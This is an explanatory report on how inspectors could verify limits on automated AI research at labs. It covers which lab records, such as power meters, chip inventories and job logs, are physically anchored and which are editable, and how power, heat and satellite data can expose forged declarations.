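# Physical and editable records at AI labs, and the cost of forging them consistently

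## What inspectors would compare at an AI lab

Companies and governments have begun to discuss agreements that would slow the development of advanced AI. Any such agreement needs verification, a way for outsiders to check that a lab complies, and the simplest way is to visit the lab and compare its records. A record is any stored statement about what a lab has, used or did, whether on paper, in a database or in a device. Suppose an agreement limits how much computation a lab may use for automated AI research, and a lab declares that it used very little. An inspector would ask for the data center's power bills, the inventory of its chips, the list of research projects and the job log, which lists the computations that ran there, how long each took and how many chips it used.

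If the declaration is true, the four should be consistent with each other. Otherwise, at least one is probably false or incomplete, and the inspector has to find out which.

### Automated AI research

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the work of AI researchers, which is to propose experiments, write the code, run it and use the results to build a better system. The better system can then do the same work faster, and this loop is called recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI lab Anthropic, made the best-known case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he argued that labs should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can catch up. The loop is a large part of his worry. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he thinks it is already emerging across the industry and could move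 faster than the effort to keep AI systems safe.

A restriction could limit inputs and methods, such as computation or the use of AI to automate AI research, which ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats as the most representative proposal for pacing so far. It could also impose a waiting period. In late November Amodei suggested that American law should require a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one, according to an Axios report reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). An inspector would need to know how much computation a lab used to check a cap, and which model did the work and on what date to check a waiting period. Under either rule, the inspector must also know what a given computation was for.

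Many people doubt the whole project, including David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council. He called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, arguing that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and small firms can't. His objection concerns whether to have the rules, which is a separate question from whether anyone could check compliance. Checking compliance starts with what happens inside a data center.

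### Chips, hours and idle capacity

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's TPUs. Labs run thousands of them in data centers, which supply power, cooling and network links. Labs usually log accelerator use in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour. Training is the computation that produces a model. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Idle capacity consists of accelerators that are available but have no job to run.

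Automated AI research uses both inference, as when a model writes the code for an experiment, and training, as when the experiment trains a small model to test an idea. So even an exact breakdown of a lab's GPU-hours into training and inference wouldn't show an inspector how much research its models did. The type of chip wouldn't show this either, because most chips that run AI can also train it, as MIRI's *Summary* of its verification study points out (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival). In the log, research differs from other computation mainly in its purpose label, which records what the computation was for.

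In an invented example, a lab with 20,000 accelerators has 20,000 × 720 = 14.4 million GPU-hours available in a 30-day month. Its job log shows 9 million for serving customers, 3 million for training new models, 0.4 million for automated research and 2 million idle. These entries add up to the 14.4 million available, as they should.

### One false record and a set that agrees

Now suppose that the lab really spent 2.4 million GPU-hours on automated research, including the 2 million hours logged as idle, and that it has forged only the job log. A working accelerator draws more power than an idle one. If the difference is one kilowatt, including cooling, the month's power bill will show 2 million kilowatt-hours more than the logged jobs would account for, which an inspector could find with simple arithmetic.

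To get a false log past this check, the lab would also have to falsify the power bill and change the utility's own copy by the same amount. The lab would need a consistent forgery, meaning a set of false records that agree with each other and with every true record the inspector can see. Matching the true records is the hard part, because the lab may not know everything the inspector has seen, and one true record it overlooked can be enough to expose the false ones.

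A different false entry would conflict with different records. If the log listed those 2 million hours as customer service, it would still match the power bill and the chip inventory, because the chips did run. It would conflict with the project list, the volume of customer traffic and perhaps the accounts. The chance of detecting a forgery therefore depends on which true records overlap with it, and another power meter would not help an inspector who needs to check the purpose label.

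A contradiction gives the inspector a reason to ask for more information, but it doesn't prove cheating. Clerks make mistakes. Two honest measurements of the same quantity also usually differ a little, so the inspector has to allow for an error band, the range within which they may differ.

### How nuclear inspectors compare sources

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks whether states divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long experience with declarations that may be false. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. The agency sorts its information into three streams. The first is what the state itself reports, by obligation or voluntarily. The second is what the agency's staff collect, mostly in inspections. The third is everything else: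 news reports, scientific papers, the agency's databases, and what states volunteer about other states. Analysts compare the streams for each state about once a year, and Krawec credits the overlap between streams with making the system work.

In Krawec's account, a nuclear facility must count and measure all its material and submit a list giving the type, quantity, form and exact location of each item, plus any changes since the last report. The agency compares that list with what inspectors measured on site and calculates whether anything is missing. For AI, Krawec sketches a "Hardware Inventory Report", which would cover a data center's chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment and go to the inspecting body in confidence.

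At the imaginary lab, all four records belong to the first stream if the lab hands them over. The inspector's own count of the chips and readings from a meter the inspector installed would belong to the second. The third would include the utility's copy of the power bill, the chip seller's shipping records, or a tip from an employee. The same bill is stronger evidence when it comes from the utility than when it comes from the lab because of custody, meaning who controls an instrument or a record and so could alter it. But custody can be a misleading guide. A utility is a fairly independent source if the company is cheating alone, and a much weaker one if the government that regulates the utility is taking part.

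Krawec rates the hardware report as hardly feasible for now, because it requires a central body with the power to demand it. She rates an open-source database on AI as the most feasible, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's consent. The IAEA's own database takes in new items twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each one by hand. However, an open-source database would reveal less than the other information streams about what happens inside a building.

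The analogy is also weak for GPU-hours. Inspectors can weigh the plutonium in a store and expect an explanation for any that has gone since last month, and they can check chips in a similar way. But a finished computation leaves nothing to count, so inspectors depend on whatever somebody recorded or saved at the time.

### What the feasibility studies found

Three long studies examine whether outsiders could verify compliance with rules on AI computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides verification into two tasks: confirming that the declared uses of computation are what the lab claims, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centers. The paper describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on security features inside the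 chips, taps on the network between chips, and external sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

The sensor layer is close to the inspection described above. Inspectors would check that the declared computations are accurate, and then that they add up to the total expected from the power readings. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but these answers are theoretical. They are drawn from the literature, 18 expert interviews and the team's own analysis, in a draft that had not been formally peer reviewed. Baker and colleagues concede that a determined cheater could probably get around the chip-based and device-based layers until engineers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need less preparation, but how well they work depends on how many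 accomplices a violation requires and how loyal those accomplices are. The paper also covers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, and a limit on automated research might well have to reach smaller efforts.

In the same month, July 2025, an Oxford-led group reached a similar verdict in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Harack, Trager and colleagues rate rules on data-center computation as unverifiable if they took effect immediately, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. One scheme they consider workable needs special verification hardware in the data centers, plus a separate data center that both sides have checked and trust to run tests without leaking secrets. Their ratings rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that labs will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency.

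The MIRI study, which Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart first published in November 2024, is the most definite about what could start soon. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras almost immediately with existing technology. To learn what the chips did, MIRI suggests that data centers log their activity, that inspectors re-run some of it on hardware both sides trust, and that they classify workloads by power draw and network traffic. It warns that the indirect methods are hard to make robust against deliberate deception. Its examples are large training runs and model testing. Enforcing a cap on automated research would require a finer distinction, between kinds of work that can all look permitted.

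The three papers broadly agree that counting is feasible now, and that checking what computations were for or how they ran mostly depends on future engineering. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence because their author lists overlap. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the RAND and Oxford papers, and Scher co-wrote the Oxford one.

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, takes a more skeptical view. It describes a hypothetical US–China agreement under which a joint secretariat would receive tamper-evident records from labs, compare them with chip inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. But the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programs, so an inspector who sees enough to judge compliance also learns how a lab organizes its most valuable work and how fast a state could mobilize its computing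 power. The article cites the test-ban talks of 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the category that needed inspections most. If AI negotiators settle on a similar compromise, inspectors will see fewer records, and a forger will have fewer true records to match.

### Verification in late 2026

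Some of the engineering has begun, though it is at an early stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot system for recomputation, which means rerunning a sample of a claimed computation to check whether it gives the recorded result. The pilot combines network taps with a rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators, and the firm is also working on power analysis. Lucid Computing, a startup, has a research arm in the same field. A single rack is far smaller than the clusters of thousands of chips that the RAND authors have in mind. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, calls verification an orphaned problem, meaning that many influential people have noticed it but have not met and agreed on what to do next.

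Anthropic said in June that a pause would need a credible way to show that the leading labs had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Fortune (2026) reported in July, citing experts, that no company can credibly slow down alone and that labs want government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown.

The measures in place so far are voluntary. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the company's steps as voluntary actions. In September, several leading labs signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. On December 3, the White House announced dates for carrying it out, including an internal team and an external auditor for model safety by the end of 2026 and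 a review by an independent board committee by the end of January (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). None of the announced milestones concerns how much computation a lab uses for automated research.

Diplomacy had produced no publicly known binding limit on automated AI research by December 4. The new US–China dialogue covers methods for testing models and a channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The US Treasury secretary told reporters that the presidents did agree that humans should take part in military decisions that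 use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

If such a limit came soon, most of the special hardware would not exist yet, so the first inspectors would have to work mostly with records that labs already keep. How much they could learn would depend on what stops each record's keeper from simply changing it, and on how hard it would be for a lab to change all the records consistently.

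## What ties a record to a physical quantity

As a data center draws power, the reading on its electricity meter rises without anyone entering it. A lab that wanted a lower reading would have to change more than the number, because the energy still came through the wire. By contrast, a person or a script enters the purpose label in a job log, and the lab can change it from "research" to "customer service" without changing what any chip does.

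The meter reading is a physically anchored record, meaning its value depends on a physical quantity that an outsider can measure or count independently. The purpose label is an editable record, one its keeper can change without changing anything physical. Many lab records fall between these two, so an inspector needs a more exact test.

### Three conditions for anchoring

A record is physically anchored to the extent that it meets three conditions:

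1. **Cause.** The quantity produces the record. If the quantity had been different, the entry would have been different too, without anyone deciding to write something else.
2. **Balance.** A conservation law or a count ties the quantity to other quantities. Energy that enters a building must leave it again, mostly as heat, or stay there in a battery. A chip that leaves one room must be somewhere else.
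3. **Outside measurement.** An outsider can measure the quantity without relying on the record's keeper.

Arms control has long relied on physical measurements. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, and inspectors could not easily tell them apart from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts how experts built a detector that distinguished the missiles by their neutrons, which differed because the two carried different arrangements of warheads. Changing the paperwork would not change the neutrons the warheads emit, and inspectors can check the reading against an objective standard.

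Fujimoto and Benz also argue that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. Their argument concerns what a model will do, which is harder to verify than how much computation a lab used. Help Net Security's article about their paper, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, says that outsiders can measure the footprint of computing resources, while software leaves nothing to weigh or count.

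### When a condition fails

Suppose a lab calculates its monthly power report by multiplying its number of accelerators by their rated power and the hours in the month. Energy is conserved, and an outsider could measure it, but the lab didn't measure it to get this figure. The report would show the same total if half the accelerators had stood idle. An inspector who finds that the report matches the accelerator inventory learns nothing about whether either is accurate, because the lab calculated the report from the inventory.

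According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, reports on nuclear material carry a code for the basis of each measurement. One code means that the figure comes from measurements made at the site. Another, "labelled", means that the site took the figure from elsewhere and did not remeasure. Two entries with the same number of kilograms can therefore have quite different value as evidence. A similar code would be useful on a lab's power report.

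Balance fails for most software because copying a file does not remove the original. A record might state that a lab holds one copy of a model, on one server, and an inspector can look at the server and find the file. But a second copy elsewhere would leave no gap that anyone could notice, so this record could be false while every other record in the building stayed true. Baker and colleagues rate the physical footprint of chips and electricity as relatively large and that of datasets and algorithms as small, which is part of their reason for building verification around computation.

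A lack of outside measurement is harder to notice, because the records may look excellent. A modern accelerator can report how busy it is, and the report may be accurate. However, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that utilization counters, on-chip clocks and similar readings all come from silicon that the operator controls. An inspector could trust them only with a tamper-resistant way of reading the chip, which does not yet exist. Even if ten such readings agree, the inspector knows only that the lab's systems are consistent with each other, as they would be in a competent forgery.

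The IAEA glossary describes a nuclear case in which an operator removes material from its containers and leaves the accounts unchanged. The entries still agree with each other, but they are now false. According to the glossary, an inspector can detect the removal only by measuring the containers and comparing the result with the declared value.

### Stocks and flows

A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the number of chips in a building. A flow is an amount that passes during a period, such as the energy drawn in March or the GPU-hours used in a week. Inspectors can count stocks on the day they visit, including the chips and the transformers, the heavy units that step the grid's voltage down for the building. Last March's power draw exists only as a log, which is as editable as any other file unless an outsider captured the figures at the time.

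*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable today but notes that it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors who visit four times a year, for example, do not see the stocks between visits.

They can still use those counts to test some of what happened in between. The IAEA does this with an equation for what it calls material unaccounted for:

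MUF = (P<sub>B</sub> + X − Y) − P<sub>E</sub>

Here P<sub>B</sub> is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything the records show as added, Y is everything they show as removed, and P<sub>E</sub> is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, or what ought to be there. If a lab had 20,000 accelerators at the last count and has since recorded 1,500 deliveries and 300 removals, it should have 21,200. If the inspector counts 21,150, then 50 are missing, and either the delivery records, the removal records or the earlier count is wrong. According to the glossary, the difference should be zero for separate items like these, and any other result is a problem to investigate.

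The equation shows only net movement, so a July count would not reveal that fifty chips left in April and came back in June. The cameras in MIRI's proposal help detect such movements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says their main purpose is to ensure that declared chips do not leave.

A count of chips also doesn't show what work they did. An accelerator used for a month of forbidden research adds the same amount to the count as any other. Data centers differ most from reactors in this respect, because a reactor leaves evidence of its past use. The IAEA has reactor operators record the total heat produced over a period, because that figure helps to determine how much new nuclear material the reactor made and how much it used up. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a clean cloth and analyze the dust for traces of past activity.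 In both cases, the activity leaves material behind. Computation leaves heat, which disperses, and files, which the lab can copy or delete.

A stock can at least set a ceiling on a flow. Twenty thousand accelerators cannot deliver more than 14.4 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month, and a set of transformers can't safely carry much more than its rated power for long. Scher and Thiergart use this ceiling. After outsiders check the data center's log of what its chips did, the operator has to argue that the unconfirmed chip-hours are too few for a violation. This argument works best for ruling out violations that need most of the data center's capacity. The hidden research at the imaginary lab used 2 million GPU-hours, about a seventh of capacity, so the inspector would have to confirm more than six-sevenths of capacity before the remainder was too small to hide research on that scale.

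An instrument that keeps a running total also helps. The register on an ordinary electricity meter does not reset every month, so an inspector who reads it on January 1 and again on April 1 can subtract the first reading from the second to get the quarter's energy use, without consulting any log. The difference doesn't show on which days the lab used the energy, and this method assumes that nobody tampered with the meter between the two visits.

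For finer detail, someone has to record the flow of electricity as it happens. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the units that distribute power to each server, with tamper-evident packaging (which shows whether anyone has opened it) and cameras. Inspectors would read the meters' logs on site while the facility's owner watched, as IAEA inspectors do. These logs would also be digital files, but they would be good evidence about March because the lab didn't control them then.

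### Custody, commitment and recomputation

Custody, or who controls a record, is separate from anchoring, or whether a physical quantity determined the record's contents, though people often confuse the two. If a lab files its project descriptions with a regulator, it can no longer change the regulator's copy, but no physical quantity determined what the descriptions contain. A lab fully controls a power sensor on one of its own racks, but an inspector can check the sensor's readings by putting a second meter on the same cable.

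The IAEA treats measuring nuclear material and checking that it hasn't been disturbed as separate jobs. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes material accountancy, in which inspectors make independent measurements, as the agency's basic measure, and containment and surveillance as important complements. A seal on a container can show that nobody has opened it since the last visit, but someone still had to measure what was inside.

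A commitment is a short digital fingerprint of a record that the lab gives to an outsider early. It fixes what the lab claimed and when, and it exposes any later change to the record. It does not show whether the claim was true when the lab made it.

Recomputation tests whether a logged result is reproducible, which power readings can't show. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work ran, because a power meter cannot confirm it, and they leave that check to methods such as rerunning the work. But a successful rerun doesn't show when or where the lab did the original computation, and it gives no information about jobs that never entered the log. Baker and colleagues add that a lab might be able to fake results it never computed, so rerunning would need to be combined with further tests.

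The table compares common records on all four properties. Every row except the last assumes that the lab has made no special preparations for inspection.

| Record | Physically anchored? | Outside the lab's custody? | Committed early? | Checkable by recomputation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector's own chip count | Strongly | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Lab's chip inventory | Strongly, while the chips are there to count | No | No | No |
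| Utility's billing meter | Strongly, for total energy on that line | Yes | No, but each bill leaves a dated copy outside the lab | No |
| Lab's rack sensors, live reading | Strongly | No | Not needed | No |
| Lab's rack sensors, log of last March | Weakly, through the utility's total | No | No | No |
| Energy counter inside a chip | Weakly | No | No | No |
| Hours in the job log | Partly, through chip and power totals | No | No | Partly, from how long a rerun takes |
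| Results in the job log | No | No | No | Yes, if the lab kept the code and inputs |
| Purpose label | No | No | No | No |
| Project description filed with a regulator | No | Yes | Yes, in effect | No |
| Paper visitor book | No | No | No | No |
| Job log with a same-day fingerprint | Same as any job log | No | Yes | Same as any job log |

### Hard examples

The billing meter meets all three conditions because energy drives the reading, energy is conserved, and an inspector could install a second meter on the same line. Metrological traceability is a standard way to trust an instrument that belongs to someone else. It means, according to the IAEA glossary, that a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects the measurement to a reference.

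However, the meter measures only the energy that passes one point. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and could compare the readings with the building's cooling equipment and the heat it gives off. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models everything between the accelerators and the meter, including any energy storage. A battery there can change when a burst of work shows up in the meter readings, while barely changing the month's total. The paper bill is less direct evidence than the meter, because it also depends on the utility's billing database.

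The lab's rack sensors have two rows in the table because they produce two kinds of record, live readings and stored logs. An inspector can test a live reading on the spot. An accurate reading is a reason to think the sensor works, but it doesn't authenticate the figures for March, which have been stored on the lab's computers since then. The rack figures in the March log must still add up to roughly what the utility measured for the building. But a false division of that total among racks or days would also match the utility's measurement, so the log is weakest as evidence of the details an inspector is most likely to want.

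An energy counter inside a chip is not necessarily better evidence than a rack sensor, even though it sits closer to the computation. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_total_energy_consumption*, the reference page for the command that reads such a counter, defines the result as the energy the GPU has consumed, in millijoules, since the driver was last reloaded. The driver is the software through which a computer controls its GPU. Because the operator runs that computer, they control both how the reading is reported and when the counting starts. A counter that can be reset to zero is poor evidence of a lifetime total, whether it is in a GPU or a hard drive.

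Even with an honest operator, it can be unclear what a GPU's energy counter measures. In *Value from nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption seems to be off by a factor*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that an idle GPU's own power reading was about 32 watts. At that rate the GPU should use about 160 joules in five seconds, but the energy counter rose by only 70 to 100. This is one unconfirmed report, and it may have an ordinary explanation. But both readings came from the same GPU, so finding out which was wrong would require an external meter.

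The signed visitor book is the reverse case, a solid object but an editable record. Someone can change an entry without changing the visit it describes. A person can also walk past the desk without signing, or sign for a visit that never took place, so the visit doesn't reliably cause the entry. Once the visitors have left, nothing remains in the lobby that could be counted to check the book. Changing the ink may leave marks that an expert could find. Paper is useful if that makes the record harder to alter unnoticed, but it doesn't tie the record's claims to a physical quantity.

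A lab could falsify a job log from the start by entering 2 million GPU-hours of research as customer service, then send an outsider the log's fingerprint the same evening. A year later the fingerprint would still match because nobody had changed the log, so an inspector would be wrong to take the match as evidence that the log was true. But the lab would have had to choose its story before it knew which other records the inspector would obtain, and it couldn't change the log undetected if one of them conflicted with it.

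### The objection that every record is digital

A skeptic might say that the supposedly anchored records are as editable as the others, even though people trust them more. The utility's reading is stored as a number in a database, and the inspector's chip count is an entry on a tablet. Anyone with the right password could change either of them as easily as a purpose label.

A stored number is always easy to change, but a forger also has to make the false number consistent with everything it can be compared with. How hard that is depends on what else would have to change to match it. Records can therefore be anchored to very different degrees, as the example of the imaginary lab's 2 million hidden GPU-hours shows.

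If the lab logs those hours as customer service, they conflict mostly with entries on its own computers, such as the project list. If it logs them as idle, they also leave 2 million unexplained kilowatt-hours, which passed through the utility's meter and left the building as heat. If it omits the chips from its inventory, it must physically remove about 2,800 accelerators, enough to supply those hours in a month of nonstop work, from the racks before the inspector visits.

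How closely a record is tied to a physical quantity also depends on the claim it is used to support. Kimpson and colleagues found that power measurements alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation, because the energy an operation uses varies with operator choices that the meter cannot detect. A meter reading is therefore strong evidence of how much energy the building used, much weaker evidence of how many operations its chips performed, and almost no evidence of whether those operations were research or customer service.

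## What power and heat measurements establish

The billing meter at a data center's grid connection measures all the power the site draws from the grid. To estimate how many accelerators that power could run, an inspector has to account for the power that goes elsewhere. Transformers lose a little, and pumps, fans and lights use more. Distribution units divide the rest among the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Each server splits its share between its accelerators and its ordinary processors, memory and network links.

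Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the power a whole site draws divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, a site draws 1.2 watts for every watt its computers use. PUE is usually averaged over a period such as a year. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research organization estimates data center size from public evidence, also uses a peak PUE, the ratio when everything runs at capacity. The peak is slightly higher because cooling takes more power on hot days.

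### A site that draws 100 megawatts

Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts (MW) at a PUE of 1.2. Dividing 100 by 1.2 leaves about 83 MW for computing. If each accelerator needs 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the network, the site can run about 46,000 of them.

Epoch AI's ratios for a current NVIDIA server, the GB200 NVL72, show where the 83 MW goes. About 73 MW reaches the AI servers, and the rest runs other computing equipment. Only about 48 MW reaches the accelerator chips, which is less than half of what the utility bills for. The closer to the chips an inspector measures, the less has to be assumed:

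| Where the inspector measures | Power there | What the inspector must still assume to estimate the number of accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 100 MW | That there is no other supply, the PUE, and the power per accelerator |
| Feeds to all computing equipment | 83 MW | The power per accelerator, with its share of everything else |
| AI servers | 73 MW | The server power per accelerator |
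| Accelerator chips | 48 MW | The draw of one chip |

Power is harder to measure closer to the chips. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data center, while precise readings for each chip may require engineers to redesign the servers and add thousands of small devices. Metering the units that feed each server is a compromise between the two.

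The figure of 1.8 kilowatts is about right for current hardware. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* quotes a company filing about Colossus 2, a Memphis data center owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The filing describes at least 220,000 additional GB300 processors and over 400 additional megawatts of power for computing, or about 1.8 kilowatts per processor. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* estimates that roughly 200 megawatts of cooling at the site was enough for about 110,000 of the slightly older GB200s, which gives the same ratio. However, the filing gives only minimums and the SemiAnalysis figure is a capacity estimate, so neither is a measurement of a running chip.

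Older chips need less power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, about xAI's first Memphis site, lists 139 MW for the site's first 100,000 H100s, or about 1.4 kilowatts each. At that rate, 83 MW would run about 60,000 accelerators, so an inspector who was wrong about the chip type would be off by about 14,000. Reported chip counts can also be ambiguous. A GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, and Epoch AI has to cross-check its sources to work out whether a company has counted superchips or GPUs.

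### How far off the estimate could be

A billing meter accurate to 0.2% could be off by 200 kilowatts on a 100 MW load, which is the power drawn by about 90 accelerators. If the overall estimate has an uncertainty of 5%, it could miss about 2,300.

It doesn't take much to reach 5%. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a 3% error in the PUE and a 4% error in the power per accelerator give

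√(3² + 4² + 0.2²) ≈ 5%.

The meter at the grid connection adds almost nothing to the total uncertainty, so a better one would hardly help. A second meter on the feeds to the computing equipment would make the PUE unnecessary and so reduce the uncertainty to about 4%, or 1,900 accelerators.

The PUE is especially suspect if it comes from the lab. If a site draws 100 MW and the lab reports a PUE of 1.3 when the true value is 1.2, the inspector will calculate 77 MW of computing instead of 83 and underestimate the number of accelerators by about 3,600. The meter reading would be true, and the false record would be a ratio that few people think of as evidence. The inspector can't safely substitute a typical value either. Epoch AI cites an average of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW, while Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. For the same 100 MW site, those two values give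 about 39,000 and 51,000 accelerators.

### Power accounting

Scher and Thiergart propose a check they call power accounting. Inspectors calculate how much power a data center should draw, given the type and number of its declared chips, and compare that with what it actually draws. A good match builds confidence that the building has no undeclared chips.

At 1.8 kilowatts each and a PUE of 1.2, the imaginary lab's 20,000 accelerators would draw about 43 MW at full load. Suppose the lab declares only 17,200 of them and keeps the other 2,800 running in a room the inspector hasn't seen. The declared chips could account for at most 37 MW. If the meter reads 43 MW, something else in the building is using the other 6 MW, and a 5% measurement uncertainty is too small to explain the difference.

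However, a reading of 37 MW or less wouldn't rule out undeclared chips. All the declared chips might be busy, or some might be idle while undeclared ones work. To tell which, the inspector would need to know how busy the declared chips were, and that information usually comes from the job log, which the lab can edit. Power accounting on its own therefore works best against a lab that runs its declared chips near their limit, which most labs have a commercial reason to do because idle chips earn no revenue.

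Scher and Thiergart say the method becomes difficult when a building contains both older and newer chips, or both AI and non-AI chips. Suppose a lab has 20,000 accelerators, half of them older chips that need 1.4 kilowatts each and half newer ones that need 1.8. Together they use 32 MW, but so would about 17,800 of the newer chips or 22,900 of the older ones. An inspector who doesn't know the mix can't get a precise chip count from the total power.

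Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest converting a site's energy use into an approximate number of operations. They expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations. As a precedent, they cite economics researchers who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth was exaggerated. That comparison raised doubts about the official figures without establishing the true ones, and a power reading would often do the same for a lab's declaration.

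### Heat as a second measurement

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat, so an inspector can measure the same energy on its way out. Where water carries the heat away, the calculation is

heat flow = water flow × specific heat × temperature rise.

Warming one kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4,190 joules. If the cooling water warms by 10 degrees as it passes through the example site, each kilogram carries away about 41,900 joules. Removing 83 MW therefore takes about 2,000 kilograms, or two cubic meters, of water a second. An inspector can measure the flow with a meter strapped to the outside of the pipe, and the temperature rise with a thermometer at each end of the loop.

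Some sites evaporate water instead. Each kilogram that evaporates removes about 2.4 million joules, so removing the same 83 MW requires evaporating about 125 tonnes an hour. That is about 90,000 tonnes in a 30-day month, which ought to appear on a water bill. The billed amount would be somewhat higher because cooling towers also drain some water to stop minerals from building up. Sites with air-cooled equipment may use very little water, so their water bills would provide almost no evidence about computing.

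Heat measurements also have errors. If the two thermometers are off by a combined 0.2 degrees on a 10-degree rise, the result is off by 2%, or about 930 accelerators. The result also depends on where the inspector measures. Water coming straight from the computing equipment carries about 83 MW of heat, but the heat leaving the site is closer to 100 MW because it includes the energy used by the pumps and chillers.

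Epoch AI describes a case in which a permit for water flow agreed with an estimate of cooling capacity. A satellite image of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and Epoch AI's model puts their capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists a nominal flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's standard conversion allows 4.4 kilowatts of heat for every three gallons a minute, which gives about 212 MW. This conversion is the equation above with a temperature rise of about 5.6 degrees. Both results describe what the towers could do at full capacity, so they don't show how much heat the building produced in any particular month.

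Power and heat readings can be checked against each other because energy can't disappear. If the grid meter shows 100 MW and the cooling system removes 130 MW, there is probably a supply that the meter doesn't cover, such as a generator. If the cooling system removes only 70 MW, a meter is wrong, some heat is leaving by another route, or a battery is charging. A lab that faked its power readings would also have to fake heat readings that rose and fell with them hour by hour.

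That protection is much weaker if one control system logs both measurements. Data centers commonly have building management software that records electricity and water temperatures in the same place. Anyone who can edit one log there can probably edit the other, and an accidental fault such as a wrong clock will affect both. The inspector should then count the two logs as one source, however closely they agree. They become two sources when different parties control them, for example when the utility keeps the electricity reading and the inspector owns the flow meter.

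### Estimates from outside the fence

Outsiders can make a rougher version of this estimate without entering the site, because large cooling equipment usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's analysts find a data center in satellite images, identify its type of cooling, and count the cooling units and the fans on each one. They then estimate cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They adjust this figure for heat from power supplies and lighting to get the power of the computing equipment, then multiply by the peak PUE to get the power of the whole site. When they have no better evidence, they assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

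The air-quality permits that backup diesel generators need help to check the result, because they give the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often buy enough backup to cover the site's peak power demand, though this is becoming less common at the largest AI data centers.

Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Actual errors have been smaller. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had another reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. But it tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so its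 results so far may slightly overstate the model's accuracy.

For the example site, an uncertainty of a factor of 1.4 in either direction gives a range of 60 to 117 MW of computing, or 33,000 to 65,000 accelerators. This estimate would be enough to challenge a lab that had declared 15,000 accelerators, but too imprecise to detect 2,800 missing from an inventory.

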